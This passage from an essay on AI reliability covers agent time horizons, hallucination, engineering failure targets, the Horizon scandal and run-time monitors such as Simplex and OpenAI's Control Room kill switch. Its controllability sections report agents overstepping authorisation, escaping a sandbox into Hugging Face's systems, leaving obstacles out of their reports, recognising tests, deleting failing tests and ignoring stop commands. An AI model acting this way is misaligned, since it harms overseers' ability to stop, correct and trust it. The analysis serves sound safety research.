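Whether the failure rate is constant matters more at higher success rates. If it is constant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies a 99% horizon of 51 seconds. A Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall with time, gives 21 seconds when fitted through both measured points. METR's tasks would have to be almost free of errors to settle which is right, because a test in which 2% of the answer keys are wrong can't show that an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

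METR's data also include success rates for people. According to Ord's paper, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. He says a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but he mistakenly halves the chance of success each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it. The correct prediction is 0.4%, so people exceeded it by more than he suggests.

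An agent's 16-hour horizon isn't directly comparable with a person's 90-minute one, so the gap doesn't show that the agent is now far more reliable. The human figure mixes people of different abilities, and the task lengths come from the same sort of human attempts.

### Do agents fail more as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis that AI agents have a constant failure rate, or hazard rate. He wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was responding to Fergus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found that the rate apparently fell as a task went on, even more for people than for AI models.

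Zhao argues that this doesn't follow, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant failure rate of 1% per minute, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 10% per minute. On 10-minute tasks, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 37% of the hard ones, or 64% overall. If every task had the same constant rate, 64% success at 10 minutes would imply about 40% at 20 minutes. The agent would instead succeed 48% of the time, because most of its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with task length, even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

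Repeated runs can help tell the two explanations apart. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a 10-minute task as often as it succeeds once on an equally difficult 20-minute task. In the example, both chances are 48%. If the rate falls during a task, two successes in a row on the short task should be less likely than one success on the long task. If the rate rises, they should be more likely.

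Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, double successes were too common to fit a constant or falling rate. In the newer release, the same was true of nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but of none when the analysis included only tasks whose lengths came from timing people. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones, which the data can't confirm. Even where the result holds, it could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Checking this would require testing the same task at several lengths.

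Ord's model is therefore still a rough guide, but it overestimates how often agents succeed at short tasks, and nobody yet knows whether an agent's risk of failing at any given moment rises or falls as a task goes on.

Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These agents look more consistent than those Rabanser and colleagues tested, but that may be partly because METR's tasks range from a couple of minutes or less to many hours, so any given model will always pass some and always fail others. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that requiring an agent to succeed in four runs out of four shortens its 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 on average.

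### Carrying out a long list of steps

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single task, keeping a running total of numbers from a list. Models that did not write out their reasoning in this experiment made more errors once the record of their earlier work contained mistakes.

Making the models larger fixed only part of this. When the record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but planted errors reduced their accuracy just as they did for smaller models. Telling a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns from the record helped. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because the models are trained to predict text, and after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

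Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one go while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written-out reasoning, even very large models couldn't manage more than about six. With it, the results were far better but varied enormously:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

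If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about one in 540. The 1983 handbook estimates that a person misreads a short digital display once in 1,000 readings. At that rate, a person would have only about an 11% chance of getting through 2,176 readings without a mistake, even before doing any adding. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that in 2025 the best general-purpose model could already beat a person at this kind of repetitive work, though an ordinary program of a few lines would beat both.

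The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on it isn't enough for success at real work, where there are many possible actions and often several correct plans. But they also found that earlier errors led to later ones in more realistic tests, including GAIA. They say these findings describe current models and might change with different training.

### Why models make things up

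Language models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent style as everything else they write, an error known as hallucination. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travelling to a funeral. It answered that he could claim the reduction after his trip. Air Canada's policy ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer.

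Some of these errors come from the limits of the training text. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarises a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. Under this theorem, roughly, a calibrated model must make up facts at least as often as facts of that kind appear only once in its training text. If a tenth of the opening dates of village museums appear only once, the model should get at least about a tenth of such dates wrong. A date that appears once provides no pattern to learn from and little basis for favouring it over any other plausible date.

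The theorem concerns a model that always answers. A model could avoid those errors by declining to answer, but in 2025 Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual training and tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On GAIA, for example, an answer counts only if it matches the correct one.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One declines to answer the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76, with 24 false answers. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, and a developer who trains for the leaderboard will end up with a model like it. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 70 and the second would score 52. If it deducted three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the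 model was more than 75% likely to be right.

Karpowicz makes a stronger claim about hallucination, but it applies only under certain conditions. He treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the answer would report the parts' knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than that knowledge justifies, draw on every relevant part, and be the best that the available knowledge supports. He proves that no way of combining the parts can meet all four requirements at once when a question makes the parts compete over a fact that they all hold.

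In a second version of the theorem, the parts give probabilities, and the conflict arises when two of them assign different probabilities to the word that comes next. A third version covers a simplified model of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It doesn't require the parts to disagree, but it depends on a particular way of adding up each part's contribution to the model's confidence. Karpowicz notes that adding them up differently would again require a condition of this kind. Where the conditions don't hold, the conflict disappears, and he says he has not proved that every model or every question must fail.

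These theorems also use "hallucination" in an unusual sense, to mean confidence beyond what the parts of the model justify, even if the answer is true. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that is asked about the outcome of trade talks but has information only about the talks themselves. The model could answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying, but it is the right answer for someone who needs a reliable machine. He also shows that, in some cases, a program can check whether an answer stays within a given body of evidence, although the evidence itself may be wrong.

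Other theorists disagree about whether false answers are inevitable, partly because they are answering different questions. Karpowicz cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model must be wrong about something. He also cites Suzuki and colleagues, who show that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. Both results can be true because errors that must exist can still be rare, as in the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues.

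### Generality or training?

Several of these failures became less common while the models remained just as general. Newer models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, and in the running-total experiment, models trained to reason before answering were unaffected by their earlier mistakes. So generality can't have made these failures unavoidable. The more likely cause is how developers trained the older models. Guessing also seems to come largely from training, since it depends on what developers reward.

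Identical runs can differ even when the deliberate randomness is off. Rabanser and colleagues attribute these differences to the computers that run the models, where rounding errors depend on the order of calculations and on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Engineers can remove this variation, but this slows the system somewhat. The agent would then answer the same request identically every time, though it might still make mistakes when somebody rewords the request.

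Sensitivity to wording has more to do with generality. A system that accepts ordinary language has to handle many wordings of the same request, a problem that a form with fixed boxes avoids. Rewording did more harm on GAIA, where an agent can go anywhere on the web, than in the airline tasks, where only a few actions make sense. Agents also improved less on GAIA at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Both results fit the idea that open-ended work is harder to do reliably, but the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways. A better test would give one model the same tasks twice, once with a wide choice of tools and once with only the few it needs.

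Generality also causes gaps in knowledge. A chatbot that takes questions on any subject will sometimes get one that its training text didn't cover, such as when a village museum opened. A specialised machine such as a lift controller doesn't have to answer such questions. More data will fill some of these gaps but never all of them. The people who train the chatbot decide whether it then invents a date or says it doesn't know.

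## How could anyone show that a machine is the more reliable?

When an agent fails one airline task in five, testers have plenty of failures to count. As machines improve, failures become rarer and their rate takes longer to measure. Anyone who claims that a machine is more reliable than a person has to know what failure rate the job requires and what evidence would show that the machine meets it.

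### Targets in engineering

For large airliners, American and European regulators want any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. They based this number on accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner might have 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them. The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, and an aircraft with 100 of them that only just met every target would have a catastrophic failure about once in ten million hours.

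IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on how much the function has to reduce the risk.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
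| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The middle column covers functions that have to act at most once a year, and the right-hand column covers those that act more often or all the time.

Engineers calculate these numbers for random hardware failures. For systematic faults, IEC 61508 lists methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter at higher levels. Aviation regulators take a similar approach to software. A company can therefore follow every required method without measuring how often its program fails.

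### The rule of three

Suppose a machine gets through n independent trials without failing. If its failure probability per demand is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. For a machine that runs continuously with a constant failure rate, the same steps give a bound of 3/t on that rate after t hours without a failure.

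According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what we knew about the machine before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A failure during the test doesn't ruin it, but the bound goes up, to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

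This kind of test is practical for many comparisons with people. Swain and Guttmann estimate in their handbook that people misread a short digital display once in 1,000 readings. If a program makes no mistakes in 3,000 typical readings, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is lower than that. If the true human rate is a third of the estimate, the program needs 9,000 readings without a mistake, which a computer can still do quickly.

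### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

To support a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still take 342 years. If a failure occurs and programmers fix its cause, the program has changed and the test must start over. Running the program faster than real time in a simulator shortens the wait, but the claim then also depends on how closely the simulator matches real flights.

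In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined ways to avoid such long tests. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the intervals between failures, which lengthen as programmers remove faults, and extends it to predict the future failure rate. But nobody can safely extend a curve from failures every few hundred hours to one failure in a billion hours, and collecting data closer to the target would again take far too long. They also ruled out voting among separately written programs, since nobody could show that the programs fail independently.

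Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers on software reliability, reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They treated the unknown failure rate as something we hold beliefs about and update after a test. If we start with no opinion about the rate and the program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

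t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Its chance of failing in the next hour falls to one in a billion only after about a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who is confident of a chance that low after a test short enough to be practical must therefore have been almost as confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process or a proof, and found that none of it justified so much confidence.

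They didn't claim that programs this reliable can't exist. A large fleet may eventually fly enough hours to show that its software was good enough, but a regulator has to approve the first aircraft before that evidence exists.

### How many miles make a safe driver?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death, a distance found by dividing 3 by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

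Cars twice as safe as people could easily fail this test. We would expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance of none is only about 22%. If there is one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%. That takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

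Waymo's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles without human drivers, though their software changed along the way. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can already compare injury rates with some confidence. A car that causes fewer injuries will probably cause fewer deaths too, though the rare failures that kill people could have different causes from the ordinary ones.

### Evidence that goes out of date

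These calculations assume that the machine stays the same and that the tests are independent and resemble its real work. Both assumptions are often false for AI systems.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. If Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars received an update every month, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, that would show only that its death rate was below about 150 times the human rate. A company that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed.

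Most updates change little, so what was learned from the previous version is still useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a statistical method that uses a system's record before a change to predict its reliability afterwards. The method requires some prior confidence that the software is free of faults, because without it we can't rule out that a small edit made the program much worse.

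A system's failure rate can also change when people use it differently, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 in 10,000 requests in English and 1 in 100 in Welsh. If one test request in 1,000 is in Welsh, the overall failure rate is 1.1 in 10,000. If a council in Wales installs the same chatbot and half its requests are in Welsh, the failure rate there is about 50 in 10,000.

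The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and on its first flight, in 1996, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits of memory assigned to it. The main and backup computers ran the same program and both shut down, and the rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds into the flight. The software's good record came from slower flights, so it didn't show that the software would work on Ariane 5.

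Tests can also look more numerous than they are. Suppose a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each of them 100 times, and the system answers all 3,000 requests without an error. If the system tends to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the result is closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Random tests can't establish an upper limit on how often an attacker will succeed, however many are run, because an attacker chooses the inputs. A company can hire people to attack the system before release, but if they find nothing, that shows only that those people didn't find a weakness with the time and methods they had.

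### What can be added to testing

A proof can make a short test much stronger evidence of reliability. Suppose reviewers have studied a program's formal verification and are 90% sure that the program has no faults. If it then passes 1,000 random tests, the chance that it fails on the next demand is at most about 1 in 25,000, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if there were no proof and no prior opinion about the program. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,000 demands. The tests would probably have exposed a fault that caused failures more often, and a rarer one would seldom matter.

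Knowing how a system is built can also make some tests unnecessary. If verified code rejects every payment above £500, an agent's owner can rule out a single payment of £5,000 without testing for it, but still has to test how often the agent pays £400 to the wrong person.

Earlier operating records are useful evidence when the new job resembles the old one. IEC 61508 lets engineers argue that a component is "proven in use", but only if they can show that the earlier conditions were similar enough. Ariane 5's navigation software would have failed that comparison, but nobody made it properly.

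Conservative Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability before the test to every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that assessors rarely know that much. They may be able to justify one statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The conservative method considers every prior distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

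Kalra and Paddock's example shows how this works. Suppose that, before any road tests, engineers can justify 90% confidence that their cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most pessimistic prior that fits has two parts. In the 90% case, the rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate. In the other 10%, it is just above the human rate, because among cars worse than people, those are the likeliest to pass the test by luck. The odds that the cars are safer than people start at 9 to 1. After m miles without a death, they are

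9 × e^(0.9 × 1.09 × 10^-8 × m) to 1

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. With a prior confidence of only 50%, it takes 300 million miles, so the method doesn't help engineers who know little about their cars.

The method is also strict when the engineers' prior belief is about the same limit they want to prove. If they are 80% sure that the cars are no worse than people, and know nothing else, they can never justify more than 80% confidence, however many miles the cars drive. In the most pessimistic case, good cars are exactly at the limit and bad ones are just past it, so no test could tell them apart.

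Researchers developed the method for systems such as nuclear shutdown equipment, which engineers expect to pass testing without a failure. Self-driving cars do fail in operation, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the mathematics to records that include failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the approach could make the required testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. Justifying the 90% is the hard part, because overconfident engineers would get a reassuring answer from the same formula.

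### The Post Office and Horizon

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a computer or a person made a mistake. From 1999, sub-postmasters, the people who run local Post Office branches in the UK, kept their accounts on a computer system called Horizon. Faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls, showing money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office usually held sub-postmasters responsible for the shortfalls Horizon showed, and it prosecuted many of them.

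According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew about bugs in Horizon that a sub-postmaster couldn't notice, and didn't disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. The article reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while the Law Gazette reports more than 900 from 1999 to 2015, probably because it includes cases that other prosecutors brought. In 2019 a group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates won a civil case in which the judge found that Horizon had been unreliable. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn most of the rest.

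The law of evidence had made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer document as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing it in 1997. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission in 1995 and strongly supported repeal.

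The barrister Paul Marshall argued, according to Solicitors Journal, that the reform rested on two false beliefs: that most computer errors are obvious to the user, and that most come from what the user typed. Horizon's bugs contradicted both. A sub-postmaster could see that the total was wrong but not why, and the technical records that might have explained it belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

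Even a very reliable system doesn't justify the presumption in a case like this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 branches, and that in one year a bug creates a false shortfall in 10 of them while sub-postmasters steal from another 10. The system is right about 99.9% of the branches, but prosecutors look only at the branches with shortfalls, and half of those shortfalls are false.

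Blaming users for a machine's errors also distorts any comparison between machines and people. As long as the Post Office recorded each false shortfall as a theft or a careless mistake, its files made the computer look dependable and hundreds of sub-postmasters look dishonest or incompetent. A researcher who used those files to compare error rates would have found strong but misleading evidence that the computer was more reliable than the sub-postmasters.

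### Where reform stands

The government's consultation on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed on 15 April 2025. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Section 69, if revived, would now cover almost every email and text message that a prosecutor wanted to use.

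In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under her version, computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, about the rules in other countries. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He remarked that criminal justice there had not come to a halt. Lord Keen, for the opposition, complained that the government had already had a year to consider the responses.

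Arbuthnot left a meeting with the minister believing that she would deal with the problem through court rules instead of legislation, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. It was worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that the computer had worked. On 29 June the committee made its next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which left the rules on hearsay evidence unchanged, so neither the bill nor the June rules removed the presumption.

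The Post Office is contesting three appeals by people convicted on the evidence of older systems. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office's chairman had told MPs legislation should overturn such convictions, but said the Post Office had to follow the court process in the meantime. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is looking at about 30 more cases.

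American courts are also undecided. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now and said it would study a revised version.

### Do people have to meet the same standard?

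New drivers don't have to complete 275 million miles without a death, which would take an American driving 13,500 miles a year about 20,000 years. The examiner watches for less than an hour and relies on the long record of other people who passed similar tests. Analysts of nuclear plants wouldn't accept a claim that an operator fails only once in a billion attempts, since SPAR-H's suggested minimum for human error is one in 100,000.

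Engineering usually holds machines to a stricter standard than people, but English criminal courts have come closer to doing the reverse. If a Post Office auditor had testified from memory that £30,000 was missing, the defence could have asked how the auditor counted it. When the figure came from the Post Office's Horizon software, courts presumed it was right, and the Post Office held most of the evidence that could have rebutted that presumption.

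We have good reasons to want more evidence about a new machine than about a new driver. We know from long experience how drivers resemble one another, but a new program may fail in ways that no earlier program did. A fault in an update can also affect a whole fleet on the same day, while a driver's bad habit affects one car. However, a test of one copy of a fixed program counts for every copy in the same conditions, whereas one person's record doesn't count for anyone else.

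None of this justifies requiring a much lower failure rate from the machine. Suppose people cause 100 deaths a year at some job. If a machine would cause 50, each year of waiting for proof results in 50 avoidable deaths, but if it would cause 150, starting too early adds 50 deaths a year. It is sensible to hold both to the same limit on failures, ask for more evidence about the machine, and collect that evidence by starting with a few machines in easy conditions and adding more as their record grows.

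## What follows for AI systems that people can control?

A machine with a long record of success meets its specification reliably, but its owner may have specified the wrong thing. For example, if a company tells an agent to make its software pass every test, the agent can meet that specification by deleting the tests that fail. An agent that does this on 99.9% of jobs deletes more tests than a less reliable one that does it on 60%.

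Suppose an agent is copying a database when the owner notices that the copy is going to the wrong place and sends a stop command. If the specification mentions only a finished copy, stopping counts as a failure. A developer who trains agents to that specification will favour agents that keep copying after being told to stop.

People who want to control an agent therefore also need to specify that it stops when told and stays within the limits its owner has authorised. Engineers can measure both. For stopping, they can measure the probability of failure per demand, as they do for emergency shutdowns. This is the share of stop commands after which the agent is still acting when the allowed time runs out. The rule of three applies here too, but the test commands have to resemble real ones, which often arrive when the agent has nearly finished, so stopping an idle agent 3,000 times would prove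 very little.

An agent that meets both requirements can still do harm within its limits. For example, if its owner lets it email every customer, it can annoy them all. But the owner can stop it after the first complaints and correct the specification.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, partly because it didn't stay within its limits reliably enough. The company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model would push ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes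 turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose an agent needs a file from a shared folder and its password doesn't work. A lazy agent would give up at once, while a persistent one might find a colleague's password in an old email and use it. The owner probably wanted the agent to try again and then ask. A test that counts only finished tasks would rank the agent that used the colleague's password highest.

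GPT-6 Astra had done well on a test of this kind. OpenAI wrote the test after an incident in July, when its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A result of 0% doesn't rule out rare violations, since even 300 runs without one are compatible with a true rate of 1%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

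OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's own safety results. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people intend, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So OpenAI seems to have reversed most of the decline on scope, but not all of the decline in honest reporting. Such omissions also affect control, because an owner who never hears about the failed password has no reason to step in.

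GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes a low failure rate in tests weaker evidence of reliability, because a model that can recognise tests may behave differently in real work. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra does anything similar.

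### A simple controller in reserve

Training can make a model more likely to stay within limits. Run-time assurance can enforce some limits even if the model misbehaves. A simple, trusted component monitors a complex one and takes over when the complex one reaches a limit.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts. A complex controller does the job well but may contain faults. A simple controller that has been proved correct serves as a backup. A monitor checks whether the system is still in a safe region, a set of states from which the backup could keep it safe.

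Sha illustrated the idea with sorting a list. A fast, complicated program sorts the list first. If it takes too long or leaves any item out of order, a slow, simple program sorts the list again. The fast program must have no way to add, drop or change items, because otherwise it could delete everything and the empty list would pass the check for order. Sha also described the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup based on the simpler control laws of the older 747.

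A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how to draw the boundary of the safe region. If the car is moving at speed v and its brakes slow it at rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop once the brakes are on. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and b = 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres.

But a monitor that waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away acts too late. It checks the car only at intervals, and the brakes take a moment to grip. Let T be the longest possible time between a check that the car passes and the moment the brakes grip after a failed one. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can, at rate a, for all of that time. The car passes a check only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

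d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

The first two terms are the distance it covers before the brakes grip, and the third is the braking distance from its new, higher speed. With T = 0.5 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared, the monitor has to take over at these distances:

| Speed | Dry road (b = 5) | Wet road (b = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 17 m | 29 m |
| 20 m/s | 54 m | 98 m |
| 30 m/s | 111 m | 207 m |

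If the car passes one check, it can still stop even if it fails the next. So as long as it starts in the safe region, it never hits the obstacle. The proof uses nothing about the complex controller except its maximum acceleration, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody understands.

The arrangement also makes testing much easier. Suppose the complex controller alone would cause a crash once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and brakes fail once in 10,000 demands. If those failures are independent, the car crashes once in 10 million hours. Testing the whole car to that level would take 30 million hours without a crash, or about 3,400 years. Testing the monitor and brakes takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which engineers can arrange on a track.

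The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the monitor uses the dry-road figure of 54 metres on a wet road, the car can hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second, or 33 miles per hour. If the monitor and the complex controller use the same camera, and the camera misses a white lorry against a bright sky, both will fail.

### Stopping an AI model within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a system with part of this design, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central service called Control Room gives every research job an identity number. Before an inference engine (the software that runs the model) produces any output, it checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, the engine rejects the request. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request.

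OpenAI's kill switch doesn't rely on the research program to stop itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program may keep running, but it can't get any more output from the model. OpenAI put the check in the engines because they have only a few uniform paths to protect, while research code is scattered and changes often. This reasoning is similar to Sha's.

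The longest delay between a stop instruction and the end of the output is 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. During that delay, an agent that sends two commands a second could send 70 more, and a thousand such agents could send 70,000.

The decision to stop is the weaker part of the arrangement. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second AI model monitors each frontier model during training and can trigger Control Room to stop it. In Simplex, the monitor is a simple test that somebody has proved correct, such as the inequality for the car, but nobody has a proof like that for a language model. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or the number of false alarms.

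### What the monitor has to be able to check

For run-time assurance to give a real guarantee, its designers must be able to specify four things:

- which measurements describe the current state
- which states are safe
- how far the complex part can move the system before the next check
- what the backup should do, from any safe state, to keep the system safe

A safety system for a car can measure distances and speeds and apply the brake. Text is harder to check because a message can be harmless for 99 words and reveal a password in the hundredth, whereas a car can't jump 50 metres between two checks. Designers can guard against that leak by holding back each message until a program has searched it for passwords, which works because a password is a fixed string of characters.

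A monitor cannot detect manipulation by searching for a particular string, because whether a message manipulates someone depends on what the reader already believes and what the writer leaves out. "You should see a doctor" can be good advice or a sales trick, depending on who reads it. The effect may also take weeks to appear. People disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, so a monitor has no agreed boundary to enforce.

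The consequences of research may be unknown when the work is done. A study of how a virus enters cells could help people make a vaccine or a weapon. But the backup is easy to specify for most research jobs, because the system can stop and the laboratory loses some time. Stopping isn't a safe backup for every job that involves text, since a chatbot that goes silent in the middle of a conversation with a suicidal person could do serious harm.

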